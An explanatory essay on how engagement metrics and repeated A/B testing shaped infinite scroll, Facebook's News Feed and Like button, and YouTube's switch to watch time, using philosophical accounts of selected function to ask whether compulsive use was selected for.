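# How engagement metrics shaped news feeds, autoplay and infinite scroll, and whether compulsive use was selected for

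## Recommender systems, engagement and what it means to be selected

Infinite scroll automatically loads more material as the user of a website or app nears the bottom of the page, so the page never ends. Designers introduced it in the mid-2000s to save people from having to click through to the next page. It is now common in social media feeds. Critics often mention it alongside autoplay, which starts the next video unprompted, when they try to explain why people spend longer on an app than they meant to.

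The intended function of infinite scroll is what its makers wanted it to do. Its selected function is an effect that helps explain why companies kept it, or copied it from one another, and dropped alternatives such as numbered pages. An effect that played no part in those decisions is a side effect. A feature can have a modest intended function and a quite different selected function without anyone having lied.

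When people use a feed more than they want to, the feed's development may have selected for that overuse, or the overuse may be a byproduct of selecting for something else. The answer depends partly on what companies did and partly on what "selected" means.

### How a feed gets its order

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees. Such systems produce social media feeds, film suggestions on Netflix and product suggestions on Amazon. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes three ways posts can spread. In the subscription model, users see what the accounts they follow have posted. In the network model, they also see what those accounts reshare. In a purely algorithmic feed, whom users follow hardly matters, and they see whatever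 the software predicts they will respond to. Real platforms mix all three, but over two decades they have moved towards the algorithmic model. Even a feed limited to friends' posts depends heavily on ranking, because most people never reach the bottom. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30 percent of the posts in their feeds.

A recommender system first collects candidates, perhaps a few thousand posts out of many millions. It then predicts how likely the user is to respond to each one in various ways. Finally, it combines the predictions into one score per post and sorts the posts by score. X, formerly Twitter, published the code for its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026), and the design follows this outline closely. According to X's documentation, one component gathers posts from accounts the user follows and another finds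 posts from everywhere else. A single model then estimates the probability of each kind of engagement with each post, and the final score is a weighted combination of those probabilities. In May 2026, X added a version of the pipeline that runs from end to end (X, 2026).

The weights matter more than they might seem to. Suppose a system counts only likes and replies, and scores a post as

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply).

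Post A has a 10 percent chance of getting a like from a certain user and a 1 percent chance of a reply. Post B is more provocative, with a 4 percent chance of a like and a 3 percent chance of a reply. If likes and replies each have a weight of 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A ranks first. If the weight of a reply rises to 10, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.34, so B ranks first even though the user and the posts haven't changed.

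Engagement means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, comments, return visits and time spent. Narayanan defines it more narrowly, as scores built only from a user's moment-to-moment actions, and this definition explains why platforms rely on it so heavily. A company may want advertising revenue, contented users and perhaps some civic good, but nobody can trace the effect of a single post on any of these. Software that has to decide what to show one person in the next second therefore can't use them as a guide, but it can use engagement, which can be measured for every post almost at once.

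According to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits per day because these figures represent attention they can sell, which makes feeds "good for advertisers first and users second". That is strongly worded, and a company might reply that people don't come back to a product they dislike. The strength of that reply depends on how closely engagement matches what users want.

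### When the measure and the aim come apart

Engagement is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something a company can't measure directly. A target metric is the number that a company assigns a team or a ranking model to raise, and a proxy that was useful as a measure may work badly as a target. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers try to use them for control.

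This can happen in at least two ways, and the milder one needs no bad behaviour from anyone. Suppose a post's engagement is the sum of how much readers value it and everything else that makes people click, such as a misleading headline. Suppose also that these two parts are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. Posts that score ten points above average on engagement will then be, on average, five points above average in value and five points above average in the other part. Selecting by engagement still finds better posts than selecting at random. But half of the extra engagement comes from the other part, which nobody wanted more of, and the absolute size of that half grows as the system selects more strongly.

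The second way is worse because people respond to the target. Once creators learn that clicks bring an audience, they put effort into whatever gets clicks, even if it makes the video less worth watching. YouTube ranked by click-through rate before 2012, and according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, the result was a glut of clickbait thumbnails, many of them sexualised. YouTube then moved to expected watch time, so a click that the viewer abandons after a minute counts as one minute. This target was closer to the aim but still a proxy. TikTok treats watching a video to the end as a strong signal, and short clips are easier to finish regardless of quality. Narayanan suggests that this may be one reason why clips under 15 seconds kept dominating the platform after it lifted its limit on length.

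A proxy can also be a stated preference, such as a rating. Netflix at first tried to predict how many stars, from one to five, a viewer would give a film, and in 2006 it offered a million-dollar prize for better predictions. A star rating is a deliberate judgement, while a click may not be, and stated preferences can conflict with behaviour. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets that an engagement-based algorithm picked for them. Stated preferences can also mislead, since people may give documentaries five stars but then watch sitcoms. A conflict between the two measures therefore shows that at least one is inaccurate, but not which one.

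### The A/B test as a form of selection

Ranking models select the posts, but people choose the features around them. Large internet companies make many of these choices by A/B test, a randomised trial in which some users get a changed version of the product and the rest keep the old one.

Suppose a company with numbered pages wants to test infinite scroll. Its software randomly assigns a million users to each version and logs the target metric, say minutes per day, for two weeks. Users with numbered pages average 30.0 minutes, and users with infinite scroll average 30.3. Individuals differ enormously, but with a million in each group the differences nearly cancel. If the standard deviation between users is 40 minutes, the standard error of the gap is a little under 0.06 minutes. A gap of 0.3 minutes is therefore more than five standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large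 less than once in a million trials. Because the assignment was random, the company can conclude that infinite scroll caused the extra eighteen seconds per day, and it ships the change to everyone.

Adding 18 seconds to an average of 30 minutes a day is a small change, a rise of 1 percent, but a large company can run a great many tests. If 50 tests each produced a gain of that size, and the gains compounded without overlapping, average use would rise by about 64 percent, to 49 minutes a day. Real gains do overlap and fade, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it shows how a product could change a great deal without anyone having proposed the total change.

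The test shows whether the change affected the metric, but not whether users were glad of the eighteen seconds, unless the company measured that as well.

Repeated product testing has the form of variation followed by selective retention. *From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) lists variation, differences in fitness, and heredity as the three conditions biologists commonly give for evolution by natural selection. Product testing has a counterpart to each. Teams produce different versions, the versions differ in how far they raise the target metric, and the winner becomes the baseline for the next test. Later versions then inherit its design, as do rival companies' products when those companies copy it. Selection doesn't require the less successful versions to die out. Luque describes a simulation in which a blue ball makes two copies of itself each generation and a red ball makes one. No ball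 disappears, yet by the sixth generation there are 243 blue balls and 32 red. Similarly, infinite scroll could take over most of the time people spend online even if many websites kept their numbered pages.

The likeness is limited because mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs, whereas a product team tries things it already expects to work. That makes the process closer to trial-and-error learning than to the evolution of moths. The philosopher Justin Garson argues that this kind of learning still counts as selection, since selection requires only that one item outlast another because of what it does. An infant that finds a piercing cry brings its father faster will come to favour that cry. On Garson's view, bringing the father is then the cry's function, even though cries do not reproduce.

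Critics object that this assigns functions to too many things. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, but nobody thinks their hardness is for resisting erosion. Garson's theory therefore requires that the retention take place within a population, a condition meant to exclude such cases. Versions of a feature seem to meet this condition better than rocks do, because they compete for one place in the same product, so keeping one means dropping the other.

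### Selection for and selection of

Saying that a company selected infinite scroll doesn't explain which of its effects the company selected it for. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober distinguished between what is selected and what it is selected for, and the stock example is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, Sober (2010) imagines a population in which only some animals have hearts. Many generations later, they all do, because the animals that pumped blood did better than those that didn't. The same animals made the thumping noise, so animals that thumped also did better than silent ones. But hearts were selected for pumping blood, because that kept the animals alive, while the noise was a side effect.

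There is selection *for* a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection *of* a trait when the organisms that have it do better on average, for whatever reason. Sober (2008) points out in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* that only the first definition uses the word "cause". There was selection of both the heart's pumping and its thumping, but selection for pumping alone.

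Sober's other illustration is a toy, a closed cylinder with balls of several sizes at the top and a stack of plates below them whose holes get narrower towards the bottom. When you shake it, only the smallest balls, which are also green, reach the bottom. The toy selects for smallness, and the green balls get through because they are small. In an earlier version, which the blog post *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017) reproduces, the smallest balls are black. Sober grants there that "the black ones" is as correct an answer as "the small ones" if someone asks which balls the toy selected, but their colour does not explain why they got through.

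Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued in *What Darwin Got Wrong* that when two traits always occur together, natural selection cannot favour one over the other, so there is no fact about which was selected for. If we say that hearts were selected for pumping and not for thumping, we are saying what would have happened if the two had been separated. They thought that only a mind that chooses, or a law about which traits win, could make such a claim true. Nature has no mind, and they denied that there are such laws. Sober replies that selection for a trait is a matter of cause and effect, which Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept everywhere else. They agree that a drinker who wonders whether the whisky or the ice is making him tipsy can try each without the other. Biologists do the same when they disable one of two linked genes and then the other, and in principle someone could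 muffle a heart while it kept pumping.

Unlike nature, companies have people who choose features deliberately, but their intentions don't necessarily show what a feature was selected for. A manager may approve a version because a metric rose, without knowing why it rose. Infinite scroll, for example, spares the user a click and also removes the bottom of the page, where a reader might have paused and thought about stopping. Every user who gets one of these effects gets the other. An ordinary A/B test of infinite scroll against numbered pages compares the two designs as wholes, so a win shows selection of both effects but not which one raised the metric.

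Separating the effect of the saved click from that of the missing stopping point takes a different trial. A company could build a version that loads new posts automatically but shows a clear end-marker and pauses after every twenty. This would restore the stopping point without bringing back the click. If use fell to the level seen with numbered pages, the missing stopping point caused the extra use, whereas if use stayed high, the saved click did.

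Companies may have kept a feature both because it raised time spent and because it removed the stopping point, if removing the stopping point is how it raised time spent. The increase in time spent is the result the company could see, and removing the stopping point is a step that led to it. Saving the user a click is an alternative explanation for that step, though both might have contributed.

### Functions as selected effects

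Selection for a trait gives one way of saying what the trait's function is. The idea took shape in the work of three philosophers, and roughly it comes to this:

**F is a function of X if X is there because past Xs did F.**

Larry Wright offered the first version in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), his view was that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Wright meant this to cover both organs and tools, and its breadth led to counterexamples. Ruth Millikan tied function to copying. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) roughly defines an item as having a proper function if it is a reproduction of earlier items that performed that function, partly because of the features it copied from them, and if it exists because they performed it. She meant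 the definition to cover customs, words and artifacts as well as organs. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander 1991) defines the proper function of a biological trait as the effect for which natural selection selected it. A common formulation, which Buller sets out, adds that the selection must have been over alternative items. This condition suits product testing well, because an A/B test compares alternatives by design.

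The formula explains a trait by the effects of earlier instances of that trait, so an effect doesn't have to explain its own cause, though it can look that way. Garson illustrates this with the zebra. Stripes deter biting flies, so striped zebras in the past left more offspring than plain ones, and today's zebras have stripes as a result.

A thing's history also distinguishes what it is for from what it can do. Noses hold up spectacles, but that isn't why we have noses. A thing can also have a function it can't perform. Millikan's example is a defective can opener, which is for opening cans even if it never opens one. So observing what infinite scroll does to people today can't by itself establish its selected function. We also need to know whether that effect helped keep it in place.

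A trait's function can also change. Feathers may have spread first because they helped in mating displays, then because they kept animals warm, and later because they were useful for flight. Several philosophers therefore identify a trait's function by the recent selection that maintains it, rather than by whatever first spread it. This approach seems right for software. If designers adopted infinite scroll to save a click, and their successors kept it through years of testing because it lengthened sessions, then lengthening sessions became a selected function even though nobody altered the feature.

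García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, call this the most widely accepted of the accounts that define function by history, but they criticize it. They object that selection is a passive filter. It blocks some traits and lets others through, but organisms must already have done the physical work of living before there is anything to filter, and the theory doesn't explain that work. The objection may be serious for biology. It matters less for software, where nobody expects a test to explain how an engineer came up with an idea, and the question is why the idea was kept.

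Artifacts raise a difficulty of their own because they have makers. The standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* is something made intentionally for a purpose, which excludes by-products such as a woodcarver's shavings. Philosophers disagree about whether an artifact's function is better identified with that purpose or with its later history of selection. Using "intended function" and "selected function" as separate terms makes it possible to tell the history without first settling that dispute.

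### Compulsive use

Compulsive use is use that continues against the user's considered wishes. Its opposite is valued use, which the person would endorse on reflection. This definition is deliberately less demanding than that of addiction, since it doesn't imply a diagnosis or require withdrawal, tolerance or other clinical signs of a disorder. Someone who opens an app for one message, stays for forty minutes and regrets it has used the app compulsively for most of that time, even if it never happens again.

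The amount of time people spend on an app doesn't show whether their use is compulsive. Suppose two people each spend two hours a day on the same video app. One is learning to repair bicycles and values all of that time, while the other has tried twice this month to stop at half an hour. Their use may look identical in the company's logs, because time spent includes compulsive and valued minutes equally.

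That fact makes it harder to say whether compulsive use is like pumping or thumping. On one reading, the testing selected for time spent, and compulsion got through only because it was correlated with time spent, as greenness is correlated with small size in Sober's toy. But a ball's colour has no effect on its size, whereas compulsion may well increase time spent, because a person who can't easily stop stays longer. If so, a closer comparison is a toy in which the green dye shrinks the balls. Painting a ball green would then help it through the holes, so there would be selection for greenness.

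## What infinite scroll, the News Feed and the Like button were made for, 2005 to 2009

Two groups of designers built infinite scroll within about a year of each other, apparently independently.

### Two origins of infinite scroll

In 2005 Hugh Williams, Nick Craswell and Julie Farago were working on image search at MSN Search, the Microsoft search engine that later became Bing. In *Ideas and Invention (and the story of Bing's Image Search)*, Williams recalls that the three of them went through records of users' searches over lunch. Image search engines then showed about twenty pictures per page. Users stayed on the first page for about 75 percent of web searches, but for only 43 percent of image searches. It took eight pages to cover 75 percent of image searches. One person went past page twenty before clicking on a picture of a chocolate cake.

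If people went through the pages one at a time, at least a quarter of image queries took seven or more clicks on "next", and roughly another third took at least one, so the average was at least two clicks per query. Williams wrote that users were "suffering" through this. When a reader asked how he knew, he replied that he no longer remembered the details, but guessed that the team had watched and talked to users and had compared, before and after the change, how long people took to complete a task and how many gave up. He added that some of it was probably gut feel.

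Williams acknowledges that the simplest solution would have been a longer page, with perhaps a hundred pictures. By his figures, this would have solved most of the problem, because three-quarters of image queries ended within eight pages of twenty pictures, or 160 pictures in total. With a hundred pictures per page, those queries would have needed at most one click. Removing pages altogether spared most searchers only that click, though it helped the person looking for cake. The team called the result "infinite scroll", although it stopped at 1,000 images.

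Microsoft applied for a patent, *Object search ui and dragging object results*, on 14 February 2006 and received it four years later. In it, Farago, Williams and colleagues (2010) describe paging through results as "a slow and tedious task". Their software calculates how much scrolling space the results need, so that the scroll bar accurately shows the user's position in the list.

The patent covers infinite scroll only in combination with other features. Its first claim combines scrolling with a zoom control, a way to drag the results, and a display that lays a picture over the web page it came from. The search report in the European Patent Office's *New object search UI and dragging object results* (2009) lists a 2002 American application by Scott Lawton under category X, which marks documents that on their own cast doubt on whether a claim is new or inventive. Because Microsoft's application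 combined several features, the citation doesn't establish that Lawton had thought of infinite scroll.

Microsoft released infinite scroll to the public in March 2006, in a test version of Windows Live Search. Miksovsky (2006), in *Windows Live image search makes strides beyond Google*, found it much faster than Google's separate pages, although the scroll bar felt sluggish. Directions on Microsoft (2006), an analyst firm, noticed that the paid results in the right-hand column changed as the user scrolled, which could increase revenue from ad clicks. Infinite scroll therefore had a possible commercial benefit from its first month, regardless of what the three people at lunch intended.

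The other origin is Humanized, a small software company where the designer Aza Raskin worked. Its product, Humanized Reader, used infinite scroll to show news collected from many websites. A comment on Evert Pot's blog links to Humanized's post about the idea, and the link is dated 25 April 2006. In July, *No more “more” pages?* (Matt, 2006) brought the idea to a wider audience of web designers, and Raskin joined the discussion underneath. He wrote that someone pointed him and his colleagues to Microsoft's version only after they had come up with Reader, and that they thought Microsoft had built it badly. Microsoft was first on the public record, but nothing in that record contradicts Raskin's account that Humanized came up with the idea separately.

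Raskin's colleague Atul Varma explained the design by saying that readers can't tell from a page number what is on the page, and that clicking "next" shifts their attention from what they were reading to navigation. He added that this interruption "gives them the opportunity to leave the site", and that they often do.

This last reason complicates the usual story that a convenience for readers later turned out to keep them on the page. Varma treated saving a click and removing the stopping point as parts of one benefit. He seems to have assumed that readers who left at the page break had lost their train of thought, and he didn't consider those who had read enough. Twenty years later Raskin, who has since apologised for the invention, described the same effect to NPR as a wine glass that refills while you aren't looking. He said he had conceived infinite scroll in 2006 to help people, and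 had then recommended it to Twitter, Google and other companies as a more efficient interface.

Microsoft's scroll bar was meant to show how much was left, while Humanized used the browser's ordinary scroll bar, which jumped whenever new material arrived, so what looked like the bottom was the middle. Matt complained that this "turns your scrollbar into a liar", and Humanized added large dates between items to help people find their place. A social media feed is closer to Humanized's version because it has no fixed set of results to measure.

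### The News Feed and the protest against it

Facebook's News Feed was also meant to save clicks. For its first two years, Facebook was a collection of profile pages. To find out what friends had been doing, users had to open each profile and try to remember what had been there last time. Ruchi Sanghvi, the feed's product manager, said the idea came from watching people do this (Ingram, 2016, *How Facebook's Most Hated Feature Became the Future of the Company*). Her colleague Chris Cox remembered early talk of a "newspaper" about the people around each user.

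Facebook released the feed late at night on 5 September 2006, after about nine months of work. Users who logged in saw a running list of their friends' recent actions. In the launch note, which Nieman Lab quotes, Sanghvi told users they would now know "when your crush is single again".

Many users were appalled by the News Feed. *Facebook Users Revolt, Facebook Replies* (Arrington, 2006) cited a report that one protest group was nearing 100,000 members within a day of the launch. Mark Zuckerberg later wrote, in a post reprinted in domain-b's *One million threatened to quit Facebook when News Feed appeared* (2016), that about a million people joined a group that threatened to quit, and that some protested in the street outside the office. Facebook had about ten million users at the time, so this was around a tenth of them.

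Zuckerberg's first reply began "Calm down. Breathe. We hear you." In his next, three days after the launch, he apologized. Facebook kept the feed, but on the same day it announced new privacy settings that let people exclude particular actions from it, such as leaving a group or removing their relationship status (Facebook, 2006).

Facebook kept the News Feed because people were using the site more. Digital Trends reports that engagement had doubled by Facebook's own statistics, and that Facebook trusted those statistics over the boycott threats. Adweek's *Facebook numbers booming since Feeds launch* gives a lower estimate from the web-traffic firm Alexa, which found that Facebook's page views had been flat all year and then rose by over 40 percent in a month.

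Neither figure comes from a randomised trial. Facebook changed the site for everybody at once, so no group kept the old homepage for comparison. Students were also returning to university that month, and Facebook opened to the general public on 26 September. Some of the growth would probably have happened anyway, though nobody can now say how much. Still, if a tenth of users had left, the loss should have been visible in the figures, and neither set appears to show it.

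Arrington, who liked the feed, had expected the opposite of this rise. He praised it as "clearly designed to reduce total page views", since people would no longer have to visit their friends' pages for updates. That was a sensible prediction given the feature's purpose, but it was wrong, or at least something else outweighed the reduction. One likely explanation is what economists call a rebound effect. When each piece of news takes less effort to get, people may take in so much more of it that their total effort goes up.

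The feed also helped to spread the protest. Whenever someone joined a protest group, the feed showed this to their friends with a link to join too, according to a textbook from Saylor Academy. Facebook's executives took this as proof that the product worked, according to the World Economic Forum (2016). They had a point, but the feed's role also makes the size of the protest harder to interpret, because joining took only a click or two and the feed showed the link to people who might never have looked for it.

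### When behaviour outweighed what people said

This was an early case of a social media company having to choose between what users said and what they did. The argument for going by behaviour is that threatening to leave is easy, and people are often bad at predicting how they will feel about a change once they are used to it. Arrington guessed that if Facebook had always had a feed, users would have protested loudly at any attempt to remove it. Every major social app now has something like it, as Zuckerberg pointed out on the feed's tenth anniversary.

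But the usage data didn't really address the complaint. Much of the anger was about privacy. People objected to having their own break-ups broadcast, while page views reflected how much they enjoyed reading about everyone else's. A student could consistently find the feed fascinating and wish that nobody had it, but would have found it hard to give up alone. Arrington suggested making the feed optional, and predicted that anyone who opted out would soon find themselves "falling out of the attention stream" and come back. If so, their return would have shown that the feed was hard to do without once their friends were on it, but not that they were glad it existed.

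Some of the extra use may also have been compulsive, but neither the engagement figures nor the page views could show that.

The feed was meant to save people from checking profiles one by one. If the usage figures persuaded Facebook to keep it, then it was already being selected for raising engagement within weeks of its launch. The evidence that they did is stronger than one person's memory, because it comes from several people who built the feed, but they were speaking ten years later, when it had become an enormous success. They had also loved the feed before they saw any figures, and might have kept it anyway.

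### The Like button

Several people wanted the Like button, for different reasons. Leah Pearlman, a product manager who joined Facebook in 2006, disliked seeing posts fill up with near-identical comments of approval. A button could replace these and leave the comments for people with something to add. "My motivation was really about cleanliness and consolidation," she told The Ringer (2017). The engineer Justin Rosenstein wanted to make kindness easier. In Stanford eCorner's *No Dislike Button on Facebook* (2013), he explains that people were already using comments to encourage each other, and that he asked how little effort this could take, which turned out to be one click. He thought users who kept asking for a "dislike" button had missed the point.

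*A cursed project* (Speed, 2015) follows a timeline by Andrew Bosworth, one of the Like button's early developers, that begins in July 2007. The News Feed team wanted the button because it would help them rank posts, and the advertising team thought it might get more people to click on advertisements. Some of the button's supporters therefore wanted a ranking signal from the start, so the button was not simply a friendly gesture that was later used for ranking.

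Zuckerberg rejected the button in November 2007. He worried that people would press it instead of commenting on or sharing a post, which were more valuable responses. Work on the original design stopped for about a year. After another group revived it in December 2008, the data scientist Itamar Rosenn found in the data that the button increased comments, because likes pushed popular posts up the feed, where more people saw them. Facebook launched it on 9 February 2009.

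FriendFeed, a site that gathered people's posts from several services, had already introduced a Like button in October 2007, though Bosworth could find no sign in his old emails that anybody at Facebook had noticed. *The Like button almost didn’t make it onto Facebook* (Liedtke, 2025) shows an earlier sketch of the concept, which Bob Goodson drew in May 2005. Researchers writing for IMD, a Swiss business school, conclude that it is hard to say who deserves the credit, because many people in Silicon Valley were working on related problems and sharing ideas informally.

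### Pull-to-refresh

Loren Brichter wrote Tweetie, an iPhone app for reading Twitter, and had to fit a control for fetching new tweets on a small screen. Other apps put a refresh button in a corner of the toolbar, which he considered the most valuable space on the screen. The first version of Tweetie put the button at the top of the list instead, where people expected new tweets to appear. Users were already scrolling up to reach it, and Brichter realised that the scrolling itself could trigger the refresh.

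In Tweetie 2.0, released in 2009, users checked for new tweets by dragging the list down past a certain point and letting go. In Brichter's first version, the refresh began as soon as the list crossed an invisible line, and nothing showed that it was happening. He then added an arrow and a short instruction. He made both versions in one afternoon and tested them only on himself, adjusting the distance until it felt right. Critics later compared the gesture to pulling the lever of a slot machine, but Brichter designed it without an engagement metric and with hardly any data.

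### Finishing a task or staying on the page

Microsoft's image search had the best data of these projects, and it aimed to help people finish their searches. If infinite scroll worked as Williams hoped, people would find their picture sooner and fewer would give up. A search that took three minutes might take two, and an A/B test that favored more time spent could have rejected the design for that reason. The only evidence that the team measured task time is Williams's guess, although it fits the problem he and his co-inventors described.

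Microsoft's image search team had concluded that pages were in users' way because they clicked "next" again and again. The web search team removed pages for a different reason: it had found that most people never clicked "next" at all. In a statement that Matt quotes, the web team reported that users were now looking at more search results. This might mean that they were finding things they used to miss, or equally that they were scrolling past more useless results. One commenter asked whether looking at more results was the objective. Another predicted that people would become "Internet zombies" who lost track of what they had wanted and wandered on.

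Facebook was already judging features by how much activity they produced. It kept the News Feed because engagement went up, and Zuckerberg, who had resisted the Like button, accepted it because comments went up. None of the people involved describes time spent as the target in these years, but they weren't measuring task completion either, and it is hard to see how they could have. Checking on friends has no clear end point, unlike looking for a picture of a chocolate cake, which is done when the person finds one.

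## How testing against engagement metrics came to shape feeds and autoplay, 2009 to 2016

In one afternoon, Loren Brichter settled how pull-to-refresh should feel by trying it on himself. The companies that ran the largest feeds increasingly used A/B tests to settle such questions, and they ran so many that the choice of target metric probably came to matter more than most individual design decisions.

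### The launch routine

Product teams decide what to launch by running repeated A/B tests. A team proposes a change, such as a larger thumbnail beside each video, and tests it against the current version on the target metric. If the change wins, the team launches it to everyone, and the next proposal has to beat it. If it loses, the team drops it and tries something else.

YouTube followed this routine before it let more creators upload their own thumbnails in 2012. YouTube (2012) told creators that it had spent several months testing how custom thumbnails affected watch time and engagement, and that it was now expanding access in stages. It said it was being cautious because it used watch time to decide which videos to suggest.

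Small losses that nobody measures compound over many launches, just as small gains do. Suppose a team makes ten launches, and each adds 0.5 percent to time spent but leaves users 0.3 percent less satisfied. Time spent rises by about 5.1 percent in total (1.005^10 ≈ 1.051), and satisfaction falls by about 3 percent (0.997^10 ≈ 0.970). If the company logs only time spent, it records ten successes, and no single launch makes enough difference for users to complain.

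Half a percent is a respectable gain for a mature product. Shaped's *Optimizing Video Recommendation Systems* reports that a new ranking method raised watch time at the streaming service Tubi by 0.15 percent, and Tubi's engineers thought the method worth a paper. The total of 5.1 percent is probably too high. Test results are noisy and some proposals pass by luck, so the true gains tend to be smaller than the measured ones.

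The loss of 0.3 percent per launch is an assumption. A change can add time because people like it, and if half the launches pleased users as much as the other half annoyed them, satisfaction would end up about where it began. Both kinds pass under a rule based only on time spent, so whether harm builds up depends on which kind is more common among the changes that raise the metric.

A company would need a very large survey to detect effects this small by asking users. Suppose users rate the product at 4 stars out of 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 star. A loss of 0.3 percent is 0.012 stars. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, the company would need about 109,000 answers from each group. If one user in a hundred answers surveys, it would have to survey nearly 11 million users per group, whereas it can log time spent for every user without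 asking.

The combined effect of all ten launches is much easier to detect. If the company keeps some users on the original version throughout, the gap grows to about 0.12 stars, and roughly 1,100 answers from each group are enough to detect it. A company can therefore find out with a fairly small survey whether a year of launches has made its product worse, but it has to set aside the users who keep the original version in advance and then survey them.

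### Facebook replaces a formula with predictions

Facebook ranked its early feed by a rule simple enough to explain on a slide. At a developer conference in April 2010, its engineers described this rule, called EdgeRank. They counted every action connected with a post, such as a comment or a tag, as an "edge", and gave each edge a value:

value of an edge = affinity × weight × time decay.

Affinity was higher for people the user often interacted with. Weight depended on the kind of action, so a comment counted for more than a like, and time decay reduced an edge's value as it got older. If a close friend with an affinity of 0.5 left a comment with a weight of 4, and the decay was 0.8, the comment added 1.6 to the post's score. The software added up the values of a post's edges and put the posts with the highest scores near the top.

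By 2013 Facebook had switched to machine learning to rank News Feed. Lars Backstrom, who managed engineering for the ranking system, told the trade site Marketing Land that the model had close to 100,000 weights and that staff no longer used the name EdgeRank. The model learned from past behaviour how likely a user was to like, comment on or otherwise respond to a given post. Engineers still had to decide how much each response was worth, and they reset those values in 2018, but they could no longer use a three-part formula to see why one post ranked above another.

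A change Facebook announced in August 2013 shows how ranking and the launch routine worked together. Users often stopped scrolling before they reached all the posts the software had picked for them. Facebook tried moving unseen posts back to the top on the next visit if they were still attracting likes and comments. In the test, users responded 5 percent more to friends' posts and 8 percent more to posts from Pages, the accounts of businesses and public figures. They also read 70 percent of the posts in their feeds, up from 57 percent. Facebook launched the change, and users saw posts they would have missed, as intended. The change may also have made it harder for them to tell when they had caught up, since a familiar post no longer meant that everything below it was old.

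Ranking by predicted responses gave publishers a reason to write headlines that drew those responses. Facebook's *News Feed FYI* (2014) announced two corrections for clickbait. In ranking posts, Facebook would consider how long people stayed away from the site after clicking a link, and it would compare the number of clicks with the number of likes and comments. If many people clicked but few liked or commented, Facebook took this as a sign that the article had disappointed them.

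The first correction favoured links that kept people away from Facebook for longer, which shows that the company was willing to give up some time on its site in the short term. It may have expected readers who found good articles to return more often, in which case the rule would have served engagement over a longer period. In 2015 Facebook also began to consider how long people paused over a post in the feed, reasoning that someone might read serious news closely without wanting to press Like.

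Publishers adapted as well. Two years after the first corrections, Facebook changed the ranking again to push down misleading headlines (Ingram, 2016, *You'll Never Guess What Facebook Is Doing to Reduce Clickbait*).

### YouTube's change from clicks to watch time

YouTube had a similar problem and responded by changing its target metric. When the engineer Cristos Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations in early 2011, his team's priority was views. It had trained its recommendation software to maximise clicks, and views had shot up. In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), Goodrow gave the example of someone looking for footage of a recent fight. The software might suggest a video whose thumbnail showed a dramatic punch, but the video would be of a man in his living room talking about the punch. The viewer would then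 leave and try another. Each wrong video added a view, so views could rise because the site was failing to give people what they had asked for.

In September 2011 Goodrow emailed YouTube's leaders to argue for watch time. He began by proposing to increase it, "all other things being equal", according to *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, a blog essay that retells the story from John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*. He won the argument after about six months. On 15 March 2012 YouTube switched its recommendations to favour watch time, and daily views fell by about 20 percent.

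ClickZ's *YouTube is "on pace to eclipse TV" thanks to savvy algorithm use* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that also puts the fall in clicks at nearly 20 percent, partly because people were watching videos for longer. Some executives and creators objected. Goodrow told Business Insider that he swung between pride and panic until the figures showed that as many people were visiting as before and that watch time was rising. In October, after a further experiment that it summarised as "less clicking, more watching", YouTube began to adjust its search results in the same way.

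*Why We Focus on Watch Time*, a YouTube post for creators, gave several reasons for the change. People who watched more were presumably happier with what they had found, creators would get more attentive audiences, and there would be more opportunities to earn revenue. The post added that households watched several hours of television a day, so YouTube had "a lot of growing to do". Either concern for viewers or interest in advertising alone could have justified the change, so it is hard to tell which decided it.

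YouTube's software now favoured videos that increased the total time a viewer would spend on YouTube, including on whatever they watched next, not just the time spent on each video. A viewing session has no natural end, unlike a search for fight footage or Microsoft's image searches. Under this target, a repair video that solved the viewer's problem so well that they closed the tab would have scored lower than one that led to three more videos.

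Sources disagree on whether total viewing rose at first. YouTube wrote that viewing time across the site increased immediately. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* says that viewing time fell along with views, while the average time per video rose from 3.39 minutes in January 2012 to 3.95, or about 17 percent. If views fell by a fifth, that implies a drop in total viewing of about 7 percent. The figures may not cover the same weeks, however, and YouTube had complete logs. Business Insider, citing Adweek, reports that average watch time grew from one minute to four in a year, which is hard to reconcile with Softpedia's numbers.

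### A billion hours a day

Later in 2012, at their annual summit, YouTube's leaders set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the level at the time. Optimistic forecasts had put the figure at 400 million hours, according to the report that ClickZ quotes. YouTube reached a billion in early October 2016, according to the blog essay's retelling of Doerr's account. Goodrow announced the milestone the following year in *You know what's cool?*

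Tenfold growth in four years is about 78 percent a year. If YouTube had relied only on launches that each added 0.5 percent, it would have needed about 460, or more than two a week. Ranking certainly wasn't the only cause, because the number of people with smartphones and fast connections was growing, as was the supply of videos. Goodrow's announcement doesn't separate these causes. The goal was for total hours, so half an hour from a new viewer counted as much as an extra half hour from an existing one.

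Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, reported that YouTube used its corporate metrics to guide most business and technical decisions, including how it paid staff and built its recommendation software. An engineer there could have a personal reason to prefer a change that raised watch time, beyond thinking viewers would like it.

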